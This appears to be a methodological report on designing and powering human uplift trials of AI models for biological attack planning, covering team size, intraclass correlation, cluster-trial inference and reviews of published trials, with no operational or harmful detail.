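For members' scores on a task their team has worked on together, a reasonable planning range for the ICC is 0.05 to 0.5, with 0.2 as a working value. These values give design effects of 1.1 to 2.0 for teams of three (1.4 at the working value) and 1.25 to 3.5 for teams of six (2.0 at the working value).

The lower end of the range has the most data behind it. An ICC of about 0.05 is typical of therapy groups, and assuming a lower value would mean that working together on a plan makes people no more alike than group therapy does. The upper end is based only on the consulting groups, whose ICCs are high but imprecise. The working value is a judgement. It is slightly above the estimate for the advertising pairs because that experiment's method of crediting ads probably lowered its ICC. It is well below the consulting values because randomly formed teams should start out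 less alike than groups of firms might.

Applying the same range to both arms and to teams of three and six is also a judgement. None of these studies measured the ICC among several people who shared access to an AI model on a task like attack planning. The first published estimate from a red-team exercise would be valuable, but with only a dozen teams it would be too imprecise to settle the matter.

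The right range depends on the outcome. For questionnaires about confidence or perceived difficulty, values from 0 to 0.15 are more plausible. *AI Versus Human Feedback in Gamified Color Education*, for example, assumed ICCs of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 when planning a trial with school-style classes, but these would be too low for joint work. If members separately write up a plan the team has already agreed on, even 0.5 may be too low, and counting each team as one observation is safest.

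None of these studies can replace RAND's scores as a source for how much the scores of joint plans vary. The number of ads, the share of teams that go on nuclear alert and an expert's rating of a plan are on different scales, and the tasks are too different for a reliable conversion. Planners can follow *Too Late to Prune* and state the smallest detectable effect in between-team standard deviations, but they need data from real red teams to convert that to points.

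## Many small teams or fewer large ones on a fixed budget

With an ICC of 0.2, the working value for members' scores on shared work, the precision of an experiment with thirty-six people depends on how organisers divide them into teams. In the following table, member scores again have a standard deviation of 20 points, half the teams have AI, and the analyst compares team averages.

| Team size | Number of teams | Effective sample size | Standard error of the difference | Minimum detectable effect |
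|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 | 6.7 points | 19 points |
| 2 | 18 | 30 | 7.3 points | 22 points |
| 3 | 12 | 25.7 | 7.9 points | 25 points |
| 6 | 6 | 18 | 9.4 points | 35 points |

Teams of six have half the effective sample size of people working alone, which by itself would raise the minimum detectable effect from 19 points to about 27. The other 8 points come from the higher significance threshold needed when comparing only six team averages.

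The number of teams usually matters more than the number of people. *Cluster‐Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* notes that adding clusters can raise power even when the total number of participants falls. For example, at an ICC of 0.2, 24 pairs (48 people) have an effective sample size of 40, while ten teams of six (60 people) have an effective sample size of 30. In *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, Hemming and Taljaard (2023) advise researchers to randomise the smallest units they can without too much contamination between arms.

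If the cost per participant is the same for every team size and the ICC is positive, having participants work alone gives the most precision for a given budget. Larger teams can be better value when each team adds costs beyond those of its members.

### The best team size when each team has a fixed cost

Suppose each team costs F, for a facilitator, a room and technical set-up, and each member costs a further P, for pay and for grading their individual score. A team of m people then costs F + mP, and the number of teams the budget can buy is inversely proportional to that cost. The variance of a team average is B + W/m, where B is the variance between teams and W the variance within them. For a given budget, the variance of an arm's mean is therefore proportional to

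(B + W/m) × (F + mP) = BF + WP + mBP + WF/m

Only the last two terms depend on team size. One rises with m and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens when m² = (F/P) × (W/B). Since W/B equals (1 − ρ)/ρ, the best team size is

m = √[(F/P) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

*Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives this formula for trials with clusters in both arms. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* (Candel and van Breukelen, 2026) derives the same group size for trials with groups in only one arm.

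In this example, the budget is $120,000, and each team costs $2,000 plus $1,000 per member. At an ICC of 0.2, the formula gives a team size of √(2 × 4), or about 2.8 people. The next table shows what the budget buys at that ICC and at the two ends of the planning range.

| Team size | Teams | People | Effective sample size, ICC 0.05 | ICC 0.2 | ICC 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
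| 2 | 30 | 60 | 57.1 | 50 | 40 |
| 3 | 24 | 72 | 65.5 | 51.4 | 36 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 69.6 | 50 | 32 |
| 6 | 15 | 90 | 72 | 45 | 25.7 |

At an ICC of 0.2, teams of two, three or four give nearly the same precision on the same budget. If teams need six members to be realistic, matching the precision of teams of three takes a modest budget increase of about 14%.

The best team size falls from about six at an ICC of 0.05 to one or two at 0.5. Candel and van Breukelen recommend planning for the largest plausible ICC, which in the example means using pairs, because the trial will then be at least as precise at every lower value. They also describe a second criterion, which favours designs that stay close to the best one across the range of ICCs. Teams of three do well on it, losing only about a tenth of the achievable effective sample size at either end of the range. They prefer to plan for the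 largest ICC because the second criterion cannot guarantee a particular level of power.

Working time changes the cost ratio and therefore the best team size. At $50 an hour, a participant who works for 80 hours costs $4,000, and the best team size falls to 1.4. One who works for six hours costs $300, and the best size rises to about five. Long exercises therefore favour small teams on cost grounds, although such exercises are often meant to resemble the work of a real group.

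The example also assumes that a person working alone needs the same $2,000 of support as a team. If one facilitator can supervise a room of people working separately, most of that cost disappears. With no fixed cost, the budget would pay for 120 people working alone, giving an effective sample size of 120, far above any in the table.

### When each team hands in one plan

If a trial gives each team a single score, extra members add no observations. Power then depends on the number of teams and on the standardised effect, which is the AI's effect divided by the between-team standard deviation. A 10-point effect is a standardised effect of 0.5 if team scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and 1.0 if the standard deviation is 10 points.

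With N people in teams of m, each arm has N/2m teams. Writing d for the standardised effect, the ratio of the effect to its standard error is

d × √(N/4m)

Moving from people working alone to teams of three divides the square root of the number of scores by √3. If the trial's cost is proportional to the number of people, the move is therefore worthwhile only if the standardised effect grows by a factor of more than √3, or 1.73. For teams of six, the required factor is 2.45. With only thirty-six people, the required factor for teams of three is closer to 1.9, because the significance threshold is also higher with twelve scores than with thirty-six.

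The standardised effect can grow because AI helps teams more than individuals or because joint plans vary less than individual ones. If a joint plan always scored the average of what three unrelated people would have scored alone, the standard deviation would fall by a factor of √3 (about 1.73) and the trial would just break even. If the AI effect were 20% larger and the standard deviation 30% smaller, the standardised effect would rise by a factor of 1.71, slightly less than the √3 needed to break even.

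Fixed costs make teams easier to justify. In general, the break-even factor is the square root of the ratio of a team's cost to that of a person working alone. With the prices above, that is √(5,000/3,000), or 1.29. Grading matters a lot here because it is a cost per plan, and thirty-six individual plans take about three times as much expert time as twelve joint ones.

### Bias against precision

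A trial of pairs can precisely estimate how much AI helps pairs when the organisers really want to know how much it helps a group of six with two months to plan. The difference between those two true effects is a bias, and recruiting more pairs does nothing to reduce it. The mean squared error combines both problems in one number:

mean squared error = bias² + standard error²

Suppose a trial of realistic teams has a standard error of 0.46 points, as RAND's did, and a trial of small teams for the same money has one of 0.26. With the same spread of scores, that would take slightly more than three times as many teams. The two trials have equal mean squared errors when the bias of the small teams is

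√(0.46² − 0.26²) ≈ 0.38 points

Small teams give the better estimate on average only if AI's effect on them is within 0.38 points of its effect on realistic teams. That is a fairly small bias, less than half of the 0.8-point increase that would count as material on RAND's scale. If AI added 0.8 points to realistic teams' plans and 0.4 to small teams' plans, the trial with realistic teams would give a slightly better estimate on average, despite its much larger standard error.

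The comparison assumes that the realistic trial is unbiased, although its participants are volunteers and not attackers. If both trials are biased, the realistic trial is better only if the other trial's squared bias exceeds its own by more than 0.38². The comparison also assumes that a point means the same in both trials, and that overestimating the risk is as bad as underestimating it. If small teams probably understate the effect, a developer who is more worried about missing a dangerous model should be less willing to use them.

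The break-even bias also shrinks as the budget grows. Quadrupling the budget would halve both standard errors and reduce the break-even bias to 0.19 points. Realism therefore matters more in a large trial, while in a very small one random error may be much larger than any bias.

Even at the break-even point, the small-team trial is riskier to interpret because its estimate may be biased, and a 95% confidence interval accounts only for random error. With a bias of 0.38 points and a standard error of 0.26, the interval would contain the true effect on realistic teams only about 69% of the time. The small-team result should therefore be reported as an effect on small teams, with the possible bias discussed separately.

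Adding a few realistic teams to a trial of small teams would usually not reveal the bias. If the two estimates have standard errors of 0.46 and 0.26, the standard error of their difference is 0.53, which is too large to reliably detect a bias of 0.38 points. The planner has to judge the likely size of the bias from other evidence on whether teamwork changes the effect of AI.

A similar trade-off arises when organisers randomise individuals who might share AI output with controls. Hemming, Taljaard and colleagues (2021), in *Contamination*, calculate how much of this a trial can tolerate before it needs more participants than a trial that randomises whole clusters. The limit is

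1 − 1/√(design effect)

For clusters of three with an ICC of 0.2, randomising individuals needs fewer people than randomising whole clusters as long as less than about 15% of the control arm receives the full effect of AI. Splitting a team that writes a joint plan between arms would exceed this limit, because nearly everyone on the team would benefit from the AI. Individual randomisation is more relevant to people who work alone but attend the same session. With sessions of twelve and an ICC of 0.05, the limit is about 20%, and organisers can probably stay below it by supervising the room.

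Hemming and colleagues treat the estimate as a lower bound because contamination shrinks the measured effect. Unrealistic teams also bias the estimate, but the direction is unknown. AI might help a lone novice more than a team by supplying expertise that teammates would otherwise provide, or it might help a team more because members can check the AI's answers.

Randomising whole teams can also bias the results if organisers recruit people after assigning teams to arms. Hemming and colleagues discuss a trial of a drug against bleeding after childbirth, run through six health facilities in Uganda, in which the number and characteristics of the women recruited differed substantially between arms. In an uplift trial, people who learn that their team will have no AI may be more likely to withdraw. Organisers can largely avoid biased recruitment by filling every team before assigning any to an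 arm, though people may still leave later.

### Inference with few teams

A trial with few large teams also limits the analyst's choice of statistical methods. The t-test's cut-off for significance rises as the number of teams falls. A permutation test, like the randomisation test on RAND's scores, is limited by the number of possible random assignments of the teams.

With three teams per arm, there are only 20 possible assignments. The two-sided p-value cannot be lower than 0.10, even if all three AI teams outscore all three internet-only teams, because that assignment and its mirror image make up 2 of the 20.

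| Teams per arm | t-test cut-off at 5%, in standard errors | Smallest two-sided permutation p-value | Minimum detectable effect, in between-team standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.78 | 0.10 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 2.45 | 0.029 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 0.008 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 2.23 | 0.002 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 2.07 | below 0.000001 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 2.02 | below 0.000001 | 0.9 |

The last column uses the t-test with 80% power. Hemming and Taljaard therefore give four clusters per arm as the theoretical minimum but favour many more. A t-test can produce a p-value below 0.05 with three teams per arm, but only by assuming a distribution shape that six scores are too few to check.

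*Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) warns that two ways of calculating a permutation test's p-value can give noticeably different results when there are few possible assignments. With three teams per arm, an analyst who leaves the actual assignment out of the count of assignments would get about 0.05 instead of 0.10. Researchers should specify in the analysis plan, in advance, that the count includes it.

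Some published methods seem to need fewer clusters. Hagemann (2018), in *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small*, reports good performance with as few as three treated and three untreated clusters. Hagemann (2019), in *Permutation inference with a finite number of heterogeneous clusters*, adjusts the permutation test for clusters that vary by different amounts, and needs at least four treated clusters and a similar number of control clusters. Both methods are for large clusters, such as regions with many residents, so they don't help with teams of three, especially when each team produces only one plan.

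#### What simulations show about small-sample corrections

Analysts of individual scores often use a mixed model or generalised estimating equations (GEE), a regression method that estimates average effects while allowing for correlation within clusters. The standard versions of both assume many clusters. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* tests them on 50,000 simulated trials per scenario in which the treatment has no effect. One scenario resembles a small red-team exercise, with six clusters of five people and an ICC of 0.15. Without a correction, the mixed model produced false positives in 8.4% of trials and GEE in 18.5%. With corrections, the rate never exceeded 5.2%.

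The same study reanalyses TRIGGER, a trial of blood transfusion policies with 936 patients but only three hospitals in each arm. The large number of patients did not make up for having so few hospitals. Uncorrected methods gave p-values of 0.01 or less, but corrected ones gave 0.04 to 0.15, and a simple comparison of hospital averages gave 0.12.

Corrections that prevent false positives also reduce power. Leyrat, Morgan and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster randomised trials with a small number of clusters*, compared 12 methods, setting the true effect so that the usual sample size formula gave 80% power. With four to eight clusters in total, the comparisons of cluster averages that kept false positives at 5% had only 10% to 65% power. With 10 to 20 clusters, corrected mixed models typically had 60% to 75% power, and with 30 to 40 they generally reached 80%. A planner who uses the usual formula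 for twelve teams will therefore overestimate the trial's power.

The two simulation studies got different results for the popular Satterthwaite correction. It worked with six clusters in the first study, but Leyrat and colleagues found too many false positives in some scenarios with eight clusters or fewer. One possible reason is that their clusters varied in size, while those in the first study were all equal. For equal teams, comparing team averages avoids the problem and loses nothing. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* recommends calculating the sample size with the t-distribution, or adding one cluster per arm when testing at the 5% level.

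### The sample size targets in the 2026 guideline

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* combines its strict significance threshold of 0.005 with a small target effect. Where the field has no benchmarks, researchers should plan for a standardised effect of 0.3 to 0.4. At 80% power, the number of independent units per arm is

2 × (2.81 + 0.84)² / d²

where 2.81 is the cut-off for a threshold of 0.005 and 0.84 provides the 80% power. For an effect of 0.4, this gives about 166 units per arm. For 0.3, it gives about 296. At the usual 5% threshold, an effect of 0.4 would need about 98.

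If people work alone, the trial needs 166 per arm, or 332 in total, which is three times the median sample of the uplift studies whose organisers Paskov and colleagues interviewed. If they work in teams of three and each member is scored separately, with an ICC of 0.2, each arm needs about 233 people in 78 teams. If each team gets a single score, each arm needs 166 teams, which brings the trial to nearly 1,000 people. No published red-team experiment is close to that size. With six teams per arm, the smallest detectable effect at the 0.005 threshold is about 2.6 standard deviations, and with five per arm a permutation test cannot reach that threshold.

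However, an effect of 0.4 standard deviations may be the wrong target for joint plans. With RAND's between-team standard deviation of 0.88 points, it amounts to 0.35 points, less than half of a material increase. Under the guideline, researchers should decide in advance what difference would matter in practice, and not apply conventional effect sizes without a reason from the field. Planning for 0.8 points, or 0.91 standard deviations, reduces the requirement at the 0.005 threshold to about 34 teams per arm. The total is then about 68 teams, compared with about 40 at the 5% threshold, but a large developer or a government institute could conceivably run a 68-team trial.

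According to the same guideline, testing an interaction takes about four times the sample needed for a main effect. In a team trial, an interaction could mean that AI helps novice teams more than expert ones. A trial that can barely detect an average effect therefore provides little evidence about which teams benefit.

### Dividing the teams among more arms

Organisers often want to test several AI models, or a model with and without safeguards. Each extra arm leaves fewer teams in the others. The table shows this effect for 24 teams that each produce one joint plan, with every AI arm compared with the internet-only arm. The last column divides the 5% threshold by the number of these comparisons to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5% or less.

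| Arms | Teams per arm | Standard error of one comparison | Minimum detectable effect | With correction for several comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 0.41 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.50 | 1.47 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.58 | 1.70 | 2.01 |

All effects and errors are in units of the between-team standard deviation. On RAND's scale, going from two arms to four raises the smallest detectable effect from about 1.1 points to 1.8 with the correction. Splitting twelve teams into three arms of four would be worse still.

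If the question is whether AI helps at all, pooling the AI arms recovers much of the lost precision. With 24 teams in three arms, comparing the 16 AI teams with the eight internet-only teams gives a standard error of 0.43, only slightly above the 0.41 from splitting the teams equally between two arms. But the pooled result averages two models, and one may be useful while the other is not.

A factorial design is a better way to study two separate influences. *Covariate-constrained randomization in cluster randomized 2x2 factorial trials* describes trials in which each cluster can receive one treatment, the other, both or neither. An uplift trial could combine AI access with a technical briefing in this way. With six teams in each of the four combinations, the average effects of AI and of the briefing would each still come from comparing 12 teams with 12. Whether the briefing changes the effect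 of AI is much harder to determine, because the standard error of that interaction is twice as large. The design cannot compare two rival models unless it makes sense for some teams to have both.

Assigning more teams to one arm than the other rarely helps much. *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters* (Copas and Hooper, 2021) shows that the arm with the higher ICC should get more clusters if the variances are equal. Suppose teams of three have an ICC of 0.5 with AI and 0.1 without it. The best split of 24 teams is then about 13 or 14 with AI and 10 or 11 without, but this reduces the variance by less than 2% compared with an equal split. Copas and Hooper also suggest setting a minimum number of clusters per arm, and use ten in their example. An equal split is simpler, and safer when nobody knows which arm varies more.

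### Gaining precision without more teams

#### Baseline tests

Some of the variation between teams exists before the trial starts, and a baseline test lets the analyst remove part of it. If baseline and final scores have a correlation of r, adjusting for the baseline reduces the variance by a fraction r². A correlation of 0.7 would nearly halve the variance, which is about as good as doubling the number of teams.

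Testing individuals before they join a team helps less, because it cannot predict how well the team will work together. In the earlier example, where B is 80 and W is 320, a test that has a correlation of 0.7 with the personal part of the score reduces the variance of a three-person team's average from 187 to about 134, or by 28%. A short joint exercise by the newly formed team could also capture some of the team deviation. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends using baseline performance in the analysis and collecting the baseline data before assigning the arms, since knowing the arm could influence the results.

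In a very small trial, adjusting for a weak baseline test can widen the confidence interval, because the adjustment uses up a degree of freedom and the arms may differ in their baseline scores by chance. With twelve teams, the adjustment narrows the interval on average only if the correlation between baseline and outcome scores is roughly 0.4 or higher. *Design and Analysis Considerations for Cluster Randomized Controlled Trials*, which simulates trials with few clusters, likewise finds that adjusting is worthwhile only if the gain in precision outweighs the lost degrees of freedom.

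Having every team work both with and without AI would be more powerful still. If a team's scores on two scenarios have a correlation of 0.5, this crossover design has a quarter of the variance of a trial with the same number of teams split between two arms, although each team does twice the work. Hemming and Taljaard call crossover the best way to gain efficiency from a fixed number of clusters, but warn against it where the first treatment could affect the second period. A team keeps what it learned from AI, so the design suits uplift trials only if the two scenarios have little in common.

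#### Matched teams

Organisers can also pair similar teams and give AI to one team in each pair. If the scores of paired teams have a correlation of 0.3, matching reduces the variance of the comparison by 30%. But twelve teams make only six pairs, which halves the degrees of freedom from ten to five and raises the cut-off for significance from 2.23 to 2.57 standard errors. The correlation has to exceed about 0.25 to make up for that.

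Matching also reduces the number of possible assignments. *School-Based Sexual and Reproductive Health Services for Prevention of Adolescent Pregnancy*, the plan for a trial in Uganda, says that 5% significance requires at least four clusters per arm without matching, but at least six pairs with it. If one team drops out, a paired analysis also loses the team it was matched with. Hemming and Taljaard note that pair matching may be less useful than people expect. Larger blocks, such as four or more teams on each scenario, keep much of the benefit and use fewer degrees of freedom.

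#### Standard skill mixes

Giving every team the same mix of skills, as Mouton and colleagues recommend, should make teams in the same arm more alike. If it reduced the between-team standard deviation from 0.88 points to 0.70, a trial would need about 37% fewer teams. There is no published estimate of the actual reduction for red teams. The trial's result would apply most directly to groups with that mix, so the organisers should choose a mix that a plausible attacker would have, not simply the one easiest to recruit.

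#### Finer scoring

If scores follow a bell curve, a trial that records only whether each plan passes a mark at the median needs about 57% more teams to detect a small effect than a trial that records scores on the full scale. A pass mark far from the median requires even more teams. None of RAND's twelve main plans reached the satisfactory range, so a trial that recorded only whether plans were satisfactory would have had twelve identical results. Organisers can still report how many plans passed, as long as they base the main comparison on the full scale.

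More reliable grading also helps. At the guideline's minimum reliability of 0.70, grading errors account for 30% of the variance in scores. Raising reliability to 0.90, through clearer criteria or more graders per plan, would reduce both the total variance and the required number of teams by 22%. Since each team spends up to 240 hours on its plan, adding a few hours of grading is probably the cheapest way to gain precision.

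## What individual trials and practitioners say about realism and precision

People who run uplift experiments disagree about how much realism to give up for precision. Some randomise many participants who each work alone. Mouton and colleagues would keep realistic teams and recruit more of them. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory argue that such experiments will usually be too small for statistical tests, and that organisers should instead record in detail how people use AI.

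### Many people working alone

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the largest public trial of laboratory skills, run by the research nonprofit Active Site. Over eight weeks, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, had up to 156 hours each for five laboratory tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone, and the organisers blocked email and messaging to represent a novice without outside help. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

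The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have done anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference that 75 people per arm would have given 90% power to detect. With so few successes, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with the conventional 80% power would take about 320 people per arm, more than four times as many as took part.

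The result is more informative in percentage points. Although the trial was too small to detect a doubling, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +7 points, which excludes both the 22-point gain assumed in the planning and the 15-point gain that surveyed experts and forecasters had predicted. Luca Righetti, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR who worked on the trial, writes that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

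More detailed outcomes gave some evidence of a benefit. After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The results at different steps are correlated, because the same people attempted all the steps and nobody could reach a late step of a task without completing the earlier ones. If chance had put a few more of the capable people in the AI arm, that arm would have had higher completion rates at most of the steps even if AI made no difference.

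If the same 153 people had worked in 51 teams of three with an ICC of 0.2, their effective sample size would have been 109. Even the results of people working alone may not be fully independent. The two arms used separate rooms, and each had a morning and an afternoon session, so there were four groups of about 38 people. If sharing a room produced an ICC of only 0.01, the design effect would be 1.37 and the effective sample size about 112.

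*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found a much larger effect with far fewer people. Its 57 novices answered difficult biology questions or solved programming problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The headline result is that AI made them 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But the interval is labelled as an odds ratio, and 4.16 also fits an odds ratio better, because accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to over 17%.

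Ten of the 57 people answered most of the written questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Each person served as their own control, which removes differences in general ability from the comparison. But AI may help some people more than others, and the sample size for measuring that variation is ten, however many questions each person answered. Several answers from one person are clustered in the same way as several scores from one team. An effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but ten people provide only weak evidence of its size among novices in general.

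The two trials also tested different skills, since one had novices answer questions on a screen, which requires no manual skill, and the other had them work in a laboratory. On the questions, AI models working alone often outscored the novices who used them. In the laboratory, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Recruiting more people for either trial would have made its estimate more precise, but would not have shown how much AI helps a group that plans an attack together.

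### Whether teamwork changes the effect of AI

Trials of individuals are a good substitute for trials of teams if AI helps both about equally. The best evidence on this comes from business. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to work on real product development problems alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher.

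AI improved an individual's work by 0.37 standard deviations but a pair's by only about 0.15. One likely reason is that AI provides some of what a colleague would. Each pair had one technical and one commercial specialist. Specialists working alone favoured ideas from their own field without AI but proposed more balanced ones with it.

If the same held for attack planning, a trial of individuals would overstate the effect on pairs by about 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly 0.19 points using RAND's between-team standard deviation. That is half the bias at which a small-team trial lost its advantage in the earlier budget example. On this evidence, a trial of that size would do better to use individuals, and realistic teams would be competitive only with a much larger budget.

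That conclusion is tentative because the difference between two effects is harder to estimate than either effect, product ideas are very different from attack plans, and a pair has fewer coordination problems than a group of six. Exceptional plans may also matter more than average ones, and in the Procter & Gamble experiment, pairs with AI were especially likely to produce solutions in the top tenth. A trial of individuals could overstate the average benefit to a group while failing to show how good the group's best plans would be.

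Another argument for realistic teams is that uplift measured in an unrealistic setting may not be useful. One practitioner running a cybersecurity study asked Paskov and colleagues, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?"

More teams would be feasible, at least in terms of working time. Forty teams of three, about the number needed to detect a material effect on RAND's scale, would work up to 9,600 hours if each person had 80 hours. Active Site's participants had nearly 24,000 hours in total. Recruiting people would be harder. Active Site could recruit novices through universities and social media, but a realistic team may need a biologist, an experienced planner and someone skilled with AI. Righetti expects trials of expert teams to be substantially harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at novel research is harder to define.

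Righetti puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. He says most of the cost is fixed, so a larger trial should cost less per person. He sees a shortage of people who can run such trials as the main obstacle. Four people worked on this one for over a year. If a trial could include 40 teams of participants, running it with only 12 would be a poor use of that effort.

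### Anthropic's trials in 2026

Developers' own trials are much smaller. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic, which has since published several more. These exercises show a shift from individuals towards teams:

| System card | Task | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Laboratory protocol for a virus | 6 people with only the internet, 10 with Claude Opus 4.6, 12 with Mythos Preview |
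| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Catastrophic biological scenario | 10 people, all with AI |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Catastrophic biological scenario | 5 teams of three, all with AI |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Defence against a crop disease | 6 pairs, all with AI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Defence against a crop disease | 5 teams, all with AI |

In the April virology trial, Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training 16 hours to write a protocol. Graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, significantly fewer than people in the internet-only arm. But if scores in both arms had a standard deviation of two failures, a comparison of six people in one arm with twelve in the other would have 80% power only for differences of about three failures or more.

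Comparisons between models are even less certain. People with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for an earlier group of ten who used its predecessor, Opus 4.5. This gap may not mean that the newer model was less helpful. The earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped, and with ten people per group and a standard deviation of two, chance could easily produce a gap of one failure.

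In the same trial, Anthropic had decided to treat the result as notable if the AI-assisted average fell below 1.8 critical failures. The average was 4.3, so far above the threshold that a sample of twelve people was enough to show the result was not notable by that standard. According to the card, the best protocol with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, and at most two people had fewer than four. Given the average, the standard deviation in that arm cannot have been much above 2.5. Even at that value, the 95% interval would extend down only to about 2.7.

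The scenario exercises are harder to interpret. In April, none of the ten individuals produced a plan without critical shortcomings. This is good evidence against a high success rate, but there would still be a 5% chance of this result if 26% of such people could produce a sound plan. In June, Anthropic used five teams of three, and every plan again had critical gaps. With five teams, the corresponding figure is 45%. The June exercise involved more people but rules out a smaller range of success rates because it produced only five plans.

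Teams may still have been the better choice, since three people with different skills are closer to the actors that worry Anthropic most. However, all five teams chose the same broad class of biological agent, so their plans provide little evidence of what a team that ignored the model's first suggestion might produce.

In the crop disease exercise in June, each of six biologists worked with an expert in using AI. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs outscored all three specialist pairs, which Anthropic took to suggest that the model had "nullified" the difference in specialist knowledge. If expertise made no difference, the generalists would do this well 20% of the time. If specialists had a true advantage of half a standard deviation, the generalists would still do this well about 9% of the time.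 With so few teams, the ranking only weakly favours the explanation that expertise made no difference.

In September, Anthropic ran a similar exercise with two specialist and three generalist teams. This time the specialists did marginally better, although the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic concluded that generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise but specialists kept a modest edge. The model and the participants had changed, so both results could be right. But with only five or six teams, the rankings would often differ even if nothing had changed.

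All of the crop disease teams had AI, so there was no control group. In September, seven of nine participants said that the task would have been impossible without the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another gave similar answers. Such answers are a poor substitute for a control group. During the Active Site trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did.

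### Description in place of significance tests

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) question whether uplift trials should aim for statistical significance, given their small samples. They asked ten Los Alamos employees without laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had only the internet and five also had ChatGPT o1. Within two attempts, three people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed the procedure. Chemical analysis confirmed the protein for two of the three in the internet group and three of the four in the AI group.

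With five people per arm, a difference is statistically significant only if one arm has at least four more successes than the other. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that their pilot was too small to produce a significant result. They doubt that larger trials would solve the problem, because people differ in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and because success is hard to measure. They therefore recommend recording what happens at each step, including the number and type of mistakes, and treating observations of how people use AI as a main result.

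Their observations support part of this argument. An early version of the study used a ChatGPT model that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. A success rate would not have revealed this error. The error also suggested a possible safeguard, which is to have models refuse to give specific instructions for operating laboratory equipment. Observers also noticed that o1's long answers sometimes slowed people down. Findings like these can help a developer even when the average effect is unknown.

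The argument is weaker as a reason to give up formal comparison, because variation between people is why random assignment and large samples are necessary. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe their results as consistent with uplift, but the results are equally consistent with no effect or a harmful one. Experts also helped volunteers who were stuck, so the raw completion rates partly reflect that help.

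They also argue that regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer from uplift studies. But developers do make yes-or-no decisions when they choose whether to release a model and with which safeguards. A detailed account of five people's mistakes can help to design a safeguard, but it is little help in estimating how often the model would turn a failure into a success.

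Their suggested sample size still requires large trials. As a rule of thumb, they propose an AI group about as large as the inverse of the probability that an attacker gives up after a failure. For a dedicated attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means at least 100 people. They justify this number as a way to detect successes that occur about 1% of the time, but 100 independent attempts have only a 63% chance of producing at least one such success. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 attempts. If the attacker is a team, these figures refer to teams rather than people.

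A trial can measure whether participants succeed and also describe how they worked. Active Site recorded prompts, searches and progress through each step as well as final success, and RAND used chat logs to explain why its two models had helped so little. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a few large, rigorous studies, possibly run by a consortium, to find out where uplift occurs. Developers could then build cheaper tests around those points and run them on every new model.

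### What practitioners worry about

The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed were mostly concerned with realism. They doubted whether their tasks resembled real attacks and whether their participants resembled real attackers, who cannot be recruited. Some researchers choose a narrower group of participants to reduce variation or keep people from dropping out, but this makes the sample smaller or less representative.

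Paskov and colleagues left statistical estimation out of their classification of challenges because practitioners did not report it as one. This might mean that practitioners consider the statistics a solved problem, since methods for clustered trials have existed for decades, but it does not show that their trials were precise enough. A trial with the median sample of 110 people would have 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.54 standard deviations if everyone worked independently. If participants worked in teams of three with an ICC of 0.2, the smallest difference detectable with the same power would be about 0.64 standard deviations.

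Timing may also explain the silence, since the interviews took place in July and August 2025, while the Active Site trial was still running. Its researchers later named low power as an important limitation, and Romero-Severson and colleagues expected most laboratory uplift studies to have the same problem. Only one of the 16 interviewees worked for an AI company, so the interviews provide little information about the people who run developers' smallest trials.

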